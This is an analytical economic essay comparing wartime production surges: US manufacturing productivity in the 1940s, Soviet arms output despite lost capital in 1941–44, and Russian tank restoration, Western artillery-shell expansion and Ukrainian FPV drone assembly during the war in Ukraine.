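From 1941 to 1948, manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year and labour by 1.94 per cent. Field at first counted only private capital, which grew by 3.90 per cent a year, and found that productivity fell by 0.55 per cent a year. When he included government plant, capital growth rose to 6.75 per cent a year and the productivity decline to 1.40 per cent. Gordon's own correction therefore makes his view of wartime productivity harder to defend, because if factories had more capital than previously thought, they produced less with each unit of it.

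The choice of base year matters here too. Gordon estimated that productivity in the whole economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year in the 1930s and 3.4 per cent in the 1940s. But he measured from 1940, when many workers and machines were still idle. Productivity usually looks low in a slump, because companies keep plant and some staff that they can't fully use, and it rises when orders return. Field measured from 1941 instead, and adjusted for the unemployment that remained in that year. He found growth of 3.29 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941 and 1.80 per cent from 1941 to 1948, almost the reverse of Gordon's result. Adding Gordon's adjustments to capital lowers both rates, but growth is still faster in the earlier period. An earlier article, *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field 2008), found that productivity in the private economy outside farming grew more slowly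 in 1941–48 than before or after.

The argument for 1941 seems right. A recovery that puts idle machines back to work raises utilisation (u in the identity used here) and shouldn't count as better technique.

Between 1941 and 1948, productivity grew fastest mostly in industries that the war had deprived of capital. It rose by 3.26 per cent a year in wholesale and retail trade, 2.56 per cent on the railways and 5.87 per cent in electricity supply. Field suggests that these industries learned to be more productive because they were short of capital. Some of the growth may again have come from fuller use of existing equipment, at least on the railways, which carried huge wartime loads with cars and locomotives they already had.

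Field attributes the decline in manufacturing productivity mainly to the sudden change of products. Companies replaced machines they knew how to use with new ones and started making products they had little experience with. Rockoff compares this with Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A, when output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Shortages then reduced productivity further, as factories hoarded materials and stopped work when a part did not arrive. In the account that Conversable Economist quotes, productivity fell sharply in 1942, improved in 1943 as workers gained experience, and fell again in 1944 when factories began another round of new products.

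This is compatible with the large gains inside individual aircraft plants. Each product can become cheaper to make the longer a plant makes it, while the sector's productivity falls every time plants switch from a familiar product to a new one.

The productivity decline Field reports is also larger than it looks, because he measures capital by the value of the stock, not by the hours it runs. Suppose factories ran their machines for 30 per cent more hours in 1944 than in 1941. That alone would have raised measured productivity by about 8 per cent. In Field's figures it fell by about a tenth over those years, so efficiency for a given intensity of use would have fallen by about a sixth.

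### Objections and the price of a bomber

In 2025 the journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Field's book about the mobilisation. The symposium grew out of a conference discussion, which its introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, dates to 2023. Most of the contributors accepted Field's main argument, but Gordon did not, and Field describes him as still a sceptic.

Meyer (2025), in *Commentary on The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, raised two questions about the inputs. New workers may have been less skilled than those who left for the army, in which case Field overstates the growth of labour and makes productivity look too low. Field replied that employers valued many of the new workers for particular jobs, and that experienced men had lost much of their advantage because they were making unfamiliar goods. This answers only part of the objection,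 since novices also had less general factory experience. Meyer also distinguished the value of a machine from the service it provides in a year. Field accepted the distinction but thought it strengthened his case, because wartime capital was newer than before and included more short-lived equipment, which provides more service each year relative to its value.

Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, asked what the mobilisation should be compared with and whether better choices were available. Low productivity doesn't show that officials managed badly if any rapid change of products would have had the same effect. Field replied that the country could hardly have mobilised faster. He compares the mobilisation with a peacetime economy in which the progress of the 1930s continued. Geloso (2025), in *Understating the economic consequences of wartime mobilization*, offered supporting evidence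 from Canada.

Measuring prices is a more serious difficulty for the wartime figures. Real output is the dollar value of output divided by a price index. Bombers had no ordinary market price, so Field used the prices of consumer goods. Commerce Department officials during the war had assumed that munitions prices were flat.

Field illustrates the problem with two heavy bombers. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew farther, carried more bombs and had a pressurised cabin. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, there was no inflation and a plant that switched from the B-24 to the B-29 lost no output. If it was worth only two, prices had risen by half and real output was a third lower. The cost of each model fell as plants built more of it, but this doesn't show how many B-24s a B-29 was worth.

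On a rough calculation, manufacturing output in 1944 would have to be about 12 per cent higher than in Field's estimate to remove the whole decline in productivity since 1941. Munitions made up about 40 per cent of that output, so munitions output would have to be 29 per cent higher, which would require a munitions price index 23 per cent lower. That would be a large error, but one could reasonably disagree by more than that over the B-29. To restore the productivity growth of the 1930s, the index would have to be 36 per cent lower.

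Some evidence also suggests that efficiency rose late in the war. The War Production Board reported that employment in munitions plants fell by a million during 1944, yet munitions output for the year was 9 per cent higher than in 1943. However, the board valued output at August 1943 unit costs, which does not solve the problem of comparing old and new products.

Field acknowledges that the yearly wartime estimates are less certain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, when few factories made munitions. That comparison gives good reason to doubt that the war left manufacturing more productive, but it can't show how efficient the factories were in 1944. Most likely, productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell or stood still during the war and contributed little or nothing to the rise in output.

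Rockoff suggested that wartime success may have given engineers and managers more confidence to try new things. Field agreed with Rockoff that this is hard to evaluate. He also noted that his conclusion about the postwar years doesn't depend on a wartime decline, because factories soon stopped making most of the products they had learned to make.

### Conversion, fuller use and new capital

These figures give a rough division of the increase in war output. The fall in non-war output measures conversion. The table's estimate for new capital applies Field's weight of 0.3 to the growth of business capital, including government plant. The remainder combines additional workers, longer hours, fuller use of plant and any change in productivity, because the national figures can't separate them reliably.

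| Source of the increase in war output to 1944 | Starting from 1941 | Starting from 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion from civilian output | 45% | at most 15% |
| New business capital | about 9% | about 9% |
| More workers and hours, fuller use of plant, productivity | about 46% | about 76% |

(The capital estimate in the last column starts in 1940.)

Conversion was a large source of the surge but does not explain most of it on either count. From 1939, the largest source was people and plant that the Depression had left idle, along with people who had not been looking for work. Conversion's share was largest in 1942, when cuts in civilian output supplied more than 60 per cent of the increase.

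The figure for new capital understates how much new plants mattered to the war. Growth accounting gives every dollar of capital the same average importance, but a new aluminium smelter in 1942 was worth far more to the war than its cost suggests. Without new plants the country could not have built most of its aircraft or replaced its lost rubber, however many workers it hired. In industry alone, the War Production Board's statisticians thought new facilities had contributed slightly more than fuller use of existing ones. New capital's share of the national increase in output is small because private capital shrank by $17 billion between 1941 and 1944, at 1958 prices, while government plant grew by $39 billion, so more than two-fifths of the new plant only offset the decline in private capital.

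In the identity Q = K × s × u × a, a new tank factory raises s, the share of capital that makes arms, just as a converted car plant does. A large rise in s therefore doesn't prove that existing plants changed products. But growth that comes from a rising share has a limit. War output already took 40 per cent of GNP in 1944, so doubling it again without economic growth would have taken 80 per cent. Only 0.8 million people were unemployed, and factories had been running close to their practical limits. Further growth in arms would have depended mainly on more capital and better methods, and business capital was growing at a rate that would double it in about 19 years.

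## Soviet arms production with a shrinking industrial base

Arms output grew much faster than productive capital in the United States, and in the Soviet Union it grew even as productive capital shrank. Within six months of invading in June 1941, German forces had occupied or cut off territory with 40 per cent of the Soviet population and a third of state enterprises' fixed capital, according to Linz's *World War II and Soviet Economic Growth, 1940-1953* (1984). Before the war, this territory had produced more than 60 per cent of the country's coal, pig iron and aluminium. Yet Soviet factories made almost nine times as many tanks in 1942 as in 1940.

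Much of what economists know about the Soviet war economy comes from Mark Harrison, an economist at the University of Warwick who rebuilt its accounts from Soviet archives and more than 250 series of physical output. The output estimates below come from his *The Soviet Union* (1998) and the weapons counts from his *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000).

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
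|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product (1940 = 100) | 100 | 86 | 66 | 73 | 87 |
| Output of civilian industry (1940 = 100) | 100 | 88 | 40 | 43 | 51 |
| Output of arms industry (1940 = 100) | 100 | 160 | 369 | 455 | 498 |
| Depreciation of capital (1940 = 100) | 100 | 103 | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Steel, million tons | 18.3 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,700 | 24,000 | 29,000 |
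| Combat aircraft | 8,300 | 12,400 | 21,700 | 29,900 | 33,200 |
| Guns | 15,000 | 41,000 | 128,000 | 130,000 | 122,000 |

Depreciation, the yearly wear on capital and a rough proxy for its size, suggests that the Soviet capital stock had fallen by about 14 per cent by 1942. The true fall may have been larger, since a third of state capital lay in the lost territory and the Soviets saved only part of it. Steel and electricity output had not recovered by the end of the war. *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000) lists 12.3 million tons of steel for 1945, and 43 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, down from 49 billion in 1940.

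Annual Soviet tank output doubled every 7.6 months between 1940 and 1942, then grew by 17 per cent over the next two years. Denain and Rivière use a yearly multiplier of 1.91 for Soviet tanks, which matches the geometric mean of a 3.7-fold rise in 1942 and a 3 per cent fall in 1943. By the last quarter of 1942, total arms output was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak.

For decades the official Soviet index put the rise in arms output between 1940 and 1944 at only two and a half times. Harrison (1989), in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, showed that this index closely followed army spending on weapons. Weapons prices fell steeply during the war, so spending grew much less than output. Harrison's own index, built from counts of weapons, shows a fourfold rise. In the table, arms industry output rises fivefold because it is measured as value added, which excludes purchased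 materials.

### Moving the factories

Soviet war plans assumed that the army would fight at the frontier, and nobody had planned how to save the factories behind it. On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank works in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third, he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, on the Black Sea coast. Linz counts 1,523 industrial enterprises that moved east between July and November 1941, along with more than 6 million people. About 150 more enterprises followed in 1942 and 1943. By a rough estimate in Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2009), the evacuation involved up to an eighth of Soviet industry's assets.

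Some plants restarted quickly. The Khar'kov tractor factory left the city in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. At Cheliabinsk in the Urals, installing a new press for tank turrets would have taken four to six months in peacetime. The managers put up camp beds and brought in food so that work never had to stop, and the press was running within a fortnight. But some factories that moved in 1941 still stood idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

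The move also interrupted production. Harrison's *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (1994) shows monthly aircraft output falling from 2,200 in the third quarter of 1941 to 1,059 in the fourth. It did not pass its earlier level until the third quarter of 1942. Output of heavy and medium tanks also fell by a fifth in the fourth quarter of 1941, while light tank output nearly doubled.

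Evacuation kept part of the country's capital stock out of German hands, at the loss of some months' output, but did not add to that stock. Most of the evacuated assets were more useful for making arms than the average Soviet asset. The relocated factories also needed power, transport and housing in regions that had little to spare. The share of Soviet aircraft factories east of the Urals rose from 7 to 77 per cent in two years, and the local economy could not keep up.

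### Plants prepared for war

The Soviet economy needed less conversion to war production than the American one, because defence already took 17 per cent of Soviet national product in 1940. Harrison argues that the first five-year plan (1928–1932) aimed more to build an industry that could switch quickly to weapons than to make weapons immediately. The new tractor works suited this purpose, since tracked tractors and tanks need many of the same foundries, presses and machine tools. Well before the German invasion, hundreds of civilian plants were supplying ammunition, tank parts and special steels.

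Soon after the war began, the government formed a ministry for tanks from engineering works, including tractor and locomotive plants, that had belonged to nominally civilian ministries. Ammunition production spread much further. In 1943 it employed 646,000 people, two-fifths of whom worked for ministries outside the defence sector, including those for timber and social services.

Other preparations were less useful. Many of the mobilisation plans were superficial or fanciful, and too many arms plants stood in the exposed west and south. The Soviet Union made nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but the army immediately lost much of this stock or found it unusable. In Harrison's view, the lasting gain was that factories had learned to mass-produce weapons with interchangeable parts.

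Planners then took materials from the civilian economy. Official reports that Harrison collected give the arms industry's share of several supplies, though perhaps not on a consistent definition:

| | 1940 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled steel | 13% | 49% |
| Fuel and power | 19% | 75% |
| Building materials | 29% | 46% |
| Transport services | 11% | 44% |

Steel output had more than halved, so even with a larger share of it, the arms industry received only about 1.7 times as much steel as before the war. Arms output grew much more than that.

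### A few models in long runs

Soviet factories made a small number of weapon models in long production runs. Between 1941 and 1945 they built 142,756 aircraft of 23 models. Harrison counts 70 production runs, defined as one model made at one factory, averaging about 2,000 aircraft each. The eight longest runs made up three-fifths of the total, and one factory built 15,099 Il-2 ground-attack planes. The other 62 runs averaged 900 aircraft, so mass production accounted for much of the output but did not extend to the whole industry.

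At the start of 1944 the Soviet Union had 18 types of aircraft in production against Germany's 42, and 6 types of tank and armoured vehicle against Germany's 18. Soviet officers accepted less variety in exchange for volume, low cost and robustness, while German officers wanted specialised weapons and frequent improvements. In 1942 the Soviet Union made four times as many tanks as Germany and almost twice as many combat aircraft.

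Harrison attributes Soviet arms output to mass production after ruling out other explanations. Soviet industry had no advantage over Germany's in productivity, usable resources or mobilisation planning, so he concludes that the difference lay in how the factories worked. This argument depends on his having considered all the plausible alternatives, and he calls the evidence very imperfect. However, the fall in costs supports it. By 1943 the average weapon cost about three-fifths as much as in 1940, while the prices of civilian machinery stayed roughly stable.

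### What made up for the lost capital

Because capital fell, the other three terms in the identity Q = K × s × u × a must together have risen by more than arms output did. Harrison's estimates allow a rough division of the growth in arms output between labour and output per hour. Value added in the arms industry rose 3.7-fold between 1940 and 1942, while value added per worker rose 2.3-fold, so the number of workers grew by about 57 per cent. In engineering as a whole, hours per worker rose by 36 per cent. If arms workers' hours rose equally, the industry used 2.1 times as much labour and produced 1.7 times as much per hour.

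Inferring capital from labour requires three assumptions: that each running machine needed as many workers as before, that machines ran longer in proportion to workers' hours, and that the capital stock rose and fell with depreciation. Under these assumptions, the terms changed as follows, with 1940 as 1.

| Term | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms output, Q | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Productive capital, K | 0.86 | 0.86 |
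| Share of capital making arms, s | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Utilisation, u | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arms output per unit of capital in use, a | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On these figures, the larger share of capital accounts for a little under half of the logarithmic rise to 1942, better use of each machine-hour for about two-fifths, and longer hours for just under a quarter. The loss of capital subtracted about an eighth. By 1944 output per unit of capital in use had become the largest term. This agrees with Harrison's judgement that much of the gain came from using existing materials, labour and plant more efficiently.

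The division between s and u is the weakest part of the estimate. If capital fell by a quarter, its share in arms must have risen 2.1-fold by 1942. If plants added shifts as well as lengthening them, u rose more and s less. The estimated rise in a may be too high, because Harrison's index of gross arms output grew only fourfold by 1944, which would put a at about 1.8. Some of the rise was also recovery, since output per hour in Soviet industry had fallen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1941, as hurried rearmament and the purges disrupted the factories.

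The first months of the war give more direct evidence of spare capacity. Between the first and third quarters of 1941, production of most kinds of munitions doubled or tripled. No country could have built that much plant in half a year. Harrison attributes the increase to reserve capacity, longer hours and civilian plants that had already occasionally supplied arms.

The share s in the table covers only the arms plants. Including their suppliers would make it much larger and closer to its limit. Arms production already took three-quarters of the country's fuel and power in 1942, so even ending all other uses would have given it only a third more.

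### How much did Lend-Lease matter?

Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet state planning, put Allied deliveries at only about 4 per cent of Soviet wartime output. Harrison's estimates are higher, with net imports equal to about 5 per cent of Soviet national product in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. Most of these imports were British aid and American aid under the Lend-Lease programme. They included metals, fuel, processed food, and industrial and military equipment. The Red Army fought mainly with Soviet weapons but came to depend on imported vehicles, communications equipment, fuel and rations.

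Measuring the aid as a share of national product understates its value to an economy so close to its limits. In 1943 defence spending left 72 billion rubles of Soviet output, at 1937 prices, for consumption, investment and everything else. Net imports added 19 billion rubles to this remainder, an increase of 26 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in 1942.

Harrison's position lies between the Soviet one and the claim that aid decided the war. He argues that aid would have been useless to a country without the means to use it, but that in 1942 the Soviet effort was "surely unsustainable beyond a few more months" and growing aid was a necessary condition for the offensives of 1943. This seems right. Most of the rise in tank and gun output came before aid reached its full volume, so Lend-Lease can't explain the surge, though it probably does much to explain why the surge didn't end in collapse.

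Imported machine tools added directly to Soviet capital. Imported food, fuel and trucks helped indirectly by letting more Soviet workers and plant stay on war work or return to civilian production. Harrison calculates that soldiers and the workers who supplied them made up 52 per cent of the working population in 1942. After allowing for imports, this share fell to 42 per cent in 1943, although the army had grown.

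### The costs of 1942 and the correction

Farm output in 1942 was 61 per cent below its 1940 level, and construction was 70 per cent below. The army had taken men, horses and machinery from the villages. On one collective farm near Moscow, eight or ten women harnessed themselves to a plough. The country had little to give up, because 57 per cent of its workers had been in agriculture before the war and most people already lived close to subsistence. By 1943 the volume of goods reaching shops and markets had fallen to little more than a third of its prewar level, and household consumption per worker to about three-fifths.

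Harrison thinks at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely in 1942, many of them in besieged Leningrad or in labour camps, where one prisoner in five died that year. The state also forced arms workers to stay in their jobs, and military tribunals tried about 200,000 people a year for leaving without permission.

Official sources that Linz cites show capital formation falling from 19 per cent of national income in 1940 to 4 per cent in 1942. Harrison puts gross investment in 1942 at zero. The figures are compatible because Harrison's also counts inventories, which fell sharply. New equipment did not make up for wear, and factories were using up their stocks of materials, so some of the arms output of 1942 came from drawing down existing stocks.

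The shift to arms had also gone so far that it threatened arms production itself. Early in 1942 the railways loaded about a third as many wagons a day as before the war, and assembly plants risked standing idle for lack of metal, parts or power. Past a certain point, moving more resources into arms plants lowers the output of existing plants.

Officials saw the problem in the winter of 1941, but could manage only emergency measures until the victory at Stalingrad a year later. After that, the front stabilised, aid increased and the government set up a single system for allocating labour. Harrison regards the better planning of 1943 more as a result of military success than as a cause of it. Between 1942 and 1944, arms output rose by 35 per cent and civilian industrial output by 25 per cent, while defence spending fell from 61 to 53 per cent of national product. Part of this recovery came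 from land that the Red Army had retaken, much of it in ruins. During the war, the country lost at least a quarter of its prewar physical assets.

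## Tanks, shells and drones in the war in Ukraine

The Soviet Union kept building tanks in large numbers after 1945, and Russia inherited thousands of them in storage. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it replaced most of its lost tanks by repairing these old ones, drawing down its stock. The United States and European countries ran short of artillery shells and had few idle plants that could make more, so they had to build new capacity. Ukraine, which never had enough shells, assembled millions of small drones from motors, batteries and chips that factories abroad already produced.

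### Old and new Russian tanks

Analysts outside Russia count its stored tanks on satellite photographs. One of them, known as Jompy, found 2,088 at nine bases in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has drained 72% of its Cold War tank reserve*. The total had been 7,342 in February 2022 and 2,478 in October 2025. The stock fell by about 110 tanks a month until October 2025 and by about 49 a month after that.

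Another article from Euromaidan Press (2026) tallies Russia's tank losses and additions over the whole war. Russia began with about 3,000 tanks in service, lost around 4,400 and built perhaps 1,000. About 5,100 stored tanks were worth repairing, and by June 2026 most of these had been restored or were awaiting restoration. The army could therefore soon have about 4,700 tanks, more than it started with. On these figures, repaired tanks make up five-sixths of the tanks Russia has added or is about to add.

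Estimates for single years also show that Russia repaired more tanks than it built. Henry Boyd of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, said that Russia had put 1,000 to 1,500 more tanks into service in 2023. At most 200 of them were new, the South China Morning Post reported. For 2024, the IISS estimated that Russia added more than 1,500 repaired and new tanks and lost about 1,400, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Negotiations Effect?* (2025).

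Estimates of new tank production differ widely. Most concern the T-90M, which the Uralvagonzavod factory builds in the Urals. Militarnyi's *CIT Analysts* cites the military analyst Michael Kofman's estimate that the factory built only 28 to 30 new T-90Ms in 2024 and rebuilt about 60 more from older T-90s. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that studies the war from public evidence, thinks output rose from 60 or 70 in 2022 to more than 200 in 2024. The defence publisher Janes estimates 150 to 200 a year. Even if Russia built 300 new tanks in 2024, they made up at most a fifth of that year's deliveries. By Kofman's estimate, new tanks made up about 2 per cent.

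If the Conflict Intelligence Team is right, annual output of the T-90M tripled in two years, which is fast for a complicated vehicle. But some of the early T-90Ms were rebuilt older tanks, so the number of newly built ones is harder to trace. In October 2026, Geekweek's *Rosyjska fabryka ma problem. Zamiast budować nowe T-90M, remontuje szrot* reported that the T-90M factory was repairing damaged tanks of that model at the expense of building new ones.

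### What happened as the tanks ran out

Repair plants took the newest and best-kept tanks first. Re: Russia's *Armada Sunset* reports that the rate of withdrawal from storage had halved by 2024, and that by the end of that year no more than 500 tanks in relatively good condition remained. It predicted that the repairable tanks would run out in 2025, but in June 2026 Jompy still considered 851 tanks usable.

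According to UNITED24 Media, Jompy arrived at 851 usable tanks by first excluding about 440 T-64s, which Russian forces rarely use and have few spare parts for, and about 50 tanks at a base that mainly serves as a transit point. That left 1,598, from which Jompy deducted tanks that looked too neglected or stripped. The size of the usable stock therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much repair work is worthwhile, and the army can increase it by accepting worse tanks. If all the tanks leaving storage came from the 851, they would last about 17 months at the recent rate.

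The T-80 tank shows most clearly what happens as the stock of old hulls runs out. Russia can no longer build new T-80s because it has lost the ability to make their gas-turbine engines, so the Omsk plant that specialises in them depends entirely on old hulls. *Russia Has Only 203 Tanks Left At Its Main T-80 Plant* (JL, 2026) reposts an estimate that the plant was restoring about 15 tanks a month and had enough hulls for roughly another year. According to UNITED24 Media, analysts have also seen the plant produce more recovery and other support vehicles on T-80 hulls in place of finished tanks. Many of the remaining hulls may be too degraded to restore.

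In February 2025 the IISS forecast that Russia would lack the tanks for effective offensives after early 2026 if it kept fighting at the same pace and with the same losses (quoted in European Security & Defence, 2025). That condition was not met, because Russia changed how it fought. Drones were inflicting very heavy losses in tank attacks, and the army relied increasingly on infantry.

By late 2026 some depots were filling up again. Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Military Equipment Stocks* (2026) describes about 300 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, some new and some refurbished, at a Siberian base that was almost empty in August 2024. New T-90Ms had also gone into storage at another base. In *Russia Is Stockpiling Armored Vehicles*, Axe (2026) explains that Russia was holding most of its vehicles back from the fighting while its factories kept working.

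Restoring a stored tank and returning it to the depot doesn't give Russia more tanks, and it leaves one fewer to repair. Only new tanks add to the total, so the refilled depots don't mean that Russia has rebuilt its Soviet reserve. Restoration can raise the number of tanks ready to fight for a while, even as the stock of tanks left to repair runs out.

Repairs can also make deliveries appear to grow exponentially. Suppose Russia had repaired 500 tanks in the first year and doubled the number each year. It would have delivered 2,000 in the third year and used up the last of its 5,100 repairable tanks in the fourth. Deliveries would then have dropped to whatever the factories could build, perhaps 200 a year. The repair plants would still have had their machines and workers, but someone tracking only deliveries would not have seen the drop coming.

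### Shells for Ukraine

Stocks also supplied most of the American shells that went to Ukraine. Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that, by the Pentagon inspector general's count, the United States gave Ukraine more than 3 million 155-millimetre shells, the standard NATO artillery size. Training and foreign sales brought the total drain on its stocks above 3.6 million. Even at 40,000 a month from the first day of the war to March 2026, American plants would have made under 2 million shells, and for most of the first two years their monthly output was far lower.

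The table gives monthly output for the United States and yearly output for the European Union. Knežević (2026), in *War Reindustrialization of the EU*, compiled the European figures from company, government and research reports and regards them as indicative. The European figure for 2025 follows from Knežević's estimate that producers reached 60 to 80 per cent of the target.

| Year | US output per month | EU output per year | EU target for the year |
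|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,000 (start of the war) | 230,000–300,000 | |
| 2023 | more than 28,000 | 300,000–400,000 | about 600,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 1.0–1.4 million | 1.5–2.0 million |
| 2025 | 40,000 | 1.2–1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| 2026 | 36,000 (March) | | |

American output of 155mm shells doubled about every 20 months until the summer of 2024 and then stopped growing. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* records an early hope of 70,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of 2024. The official goal was 100,000 a month by October 2025. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that by July 2025 output had stayed at 40,000 a month for nearly a year and the army had moved the target date to mid-2026. The inspector general's lower figure for March 2026 may reflect a real fall or a different way of counting.

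European output grew faster, but mostly in one jump. It roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024 and then rose by perhaps a sixth. Some of the jump may come from comparing total output for 2023 with the rate reached at the end of 2024. Knežević writes that a new production line takes 24 to 36 months from investment to output, so plants ordered soon after the invasion would have started producing in 2024. Manufacturers also had unused nominal capacity from before the war.

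The combined American and European figures rose from about 430,000 shells a year in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2025, an average increase of 1.6-fold a year. This is close to the multiplier of 1.7 that Denain and Rivière use for the two together. Because American growth stalled and European growth slowed after 2024, the average would be a poor guide to future growth.

### The plants that shells need

One plant forges and machines the shell's steel body. A second plant fills it with explosive and packs it (Army Times, 2026). Firing the shell also requires a propellant charge, made mainly from nitrocellulose, which is cotton or wood fibre treated with acid. Car factories are of little use for this work because forging shell bodies takes heavy presses and furnaces in a particular sequence, and only specially built plants can handle explosives safely.

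The American army therefore expanded its old shell plants and paid for new ones. The most important was in Mesquite, Texas, where General Dynamics was to forge 30,000 shell bodies a month. The army issued the order in November 2022, spent $469 million and opened the plant in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, the plant had not produced a single shell body that met the specification. Chrysler's Detroit Arsenal, by comparison, took 28 months from its contract to reach its record of 907 tanks a month.

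General Dynamics tried to save time at the Mesquite plant by adapting production lines designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the newer M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. The attempt failed. Officials told the inspector general that they had accepted the risk because the machines were available and new M795 lines would have taken longer to get. The two shells have the same calibre and do the same job, so this was a much smaller change than switching from cars to guns. This is a single case, and management may have been at fault as well as the machinery, but it suggests that the kind of product a plant makes is a weak guide to how easily it can switch to a similar one.

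Altman writes that General Dynamics was reported in June 2026 to be planning to spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment, which a Turkish company had supplied. Until Mesquite works, the three older body plants in Pennsylvania and Canada can make at most 71,000 bodies a month, once their own expansion is complete. Filling capacity should grow to 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Much of it will come from a plant in Camden, Arkansas, which can fill 50,000 a month at full production, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. The slowest step limits how many shells can be made, so on these plans about half of the filling capacity would go unused.

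In Europe, the shortage was more in explosives and propellant. One producer in Poland makes most of the EU's TNT. European nitrocellulose makers use short cotton fibres called linters, and more than 70 per cent of the supply comes from China. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reports similar concerns that an American army official raised in May 2024.

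This part of the industry did have civilian plants to convert, because nitrocellulose also goes into lacquers and printing inks. Two arms companies bought such plants: Rheinmetall, which is German, took over a producer in 2025, and the Czechoslovak Group acquired another German plant. Converting them took nitrocellulose away from other users without adding to the total supply. Knežević counts the takeovers as evidence that the industry needs new investment. That seems right, though a quick switch may still have been the best available option.

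Output consistently fell short of targets. Knežević divides each year's production by the announced target and gets 67 per cent for 2023, 50 to 70 per cent for 2024 and 60 to 80 per cent for 2025. The 2024 result uses the higher target of 2 million, and against the lower one it could be as much as 93 per cent. European and British manufacturers' announcements for 2026 add up to 2.8 to 3 million shells, but given this record it would be unwise to treat that total as a forecast.

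Shells did not become cheaper either. A standard shell cost about €2,000 in 2022 and up to €8,000 in urgent purchases in 2023. Prices have since settled at €3,500 to €4,500. After adjusting for the 2023 shock, Knežević estimates that each doubling of cumulative output lowers the price by 5 to 8 per cent, compared with 10 to 25 per cent in many other industries. But this is weak evidence of how fast manufacturers learned, because the estimate uses only a handful of price points, and prices reflect profit and scarcity as well as cost.

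Russia had kept more of its Soviet shell industry. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates that Russia made 3.4 million howitzer shells in 2025, between 1.6 and 2 times as many as the EU and the United States together, though the Russian total includes smaller calibres. The service puts the price of an older 152-millimetre shell below €1,050. The Western economies are many times larger than Russia's, but they had too few suitable plants, and their total productive capital made little difference in the short run.

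### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because it lacked shells. A pilot can fly one of these small drones into a vehicle or trench, and each costs only $300 to $400, according to Just Security. The table gives the main published figures.

| Year | Military drones of all kinds made in Ukraine | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million |
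| 2025 | more than 4 million | about 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | capacity for more than 8 million |

The totals come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The defence ministry repeated the plan for 7 million in April 2026 (Wall, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, 2026). The FPV figure for 2024 is inferred from the defence minister's statement that the army's 3 million FPV drones in 2025 were almost two and a half times as many as the year before. The minister added that the overwhelming majority were made in Ukraine (Hubina, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025).

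FPV drone output rose at least 600-fold in three years, doubling in less than four months on average, far faster than in any other surge in this comparison. However, the 2022 base was tiny, and growth soon slowed. Total drone output rose 2.75-fold in 2024 and about 1.8-fold in 2025, and the plan for 2026 implies a further 1.75-fold rise. The doubling time for annual output therefore lengthens from 8 months to 14 or 15.

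The surge in drone production began in small workshops. Denain and Rivière note that these had no traditional factory infrastructure at first, and that drone production can scale up without purpose-built lines. An FPV drone has a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that controls the flight. People can assemble these parts by hand with soldering irons and simple tools, then test the drone within minutes. A new workshop can therefore start producing within weeks, whereas a shell plant takes years.

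The parts came from existing factories, most of them in China, which supplied makers of hobby drones, phones and electric bicycles. Denain and Rivière put world production of cameras at 7 billion a year. Ukraine's three million FPV drones needed one camera each, or less than 0.05% of that total. The workshops could have bought many times more cameras without making a noticeable difference to the world's camera makers.

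The surge looks far smaller when measured across the world rather than in Ukraine alone. Denain and Rivière's multiplier for the world's FPV drones is only 1.32 a year, which would mean a 2.3-fold rise over three years. Ukraine alone added about 3 million, so for this multiplier to be right, world output must already have exceeded 2 million in 2022. Their figure presumably includes many drones unrelated to the war, and it is close to their growth rate for drones of all kinds. Both multipliers can be correct, but the Ukrainian one covers a new assembly industry, while the world one covers the industry that supplied it and that supplier industry's other customers.

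The growth can have involved little new productive capital inside Ukraine. At $300 to $400 each, the FPV drones of 2025 were worth about $1 billion, much of it in imported parts. If the workshops had invested a dollar in equipment for every dollar of yearly output, which is probably too much for hand assembly, they would have spent about twice the cost of the Mesquite shell plant. Some of that equipment would have been reusable. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, using similar parts and skills. These drones, which shoot down other drones, were a fairly new product.

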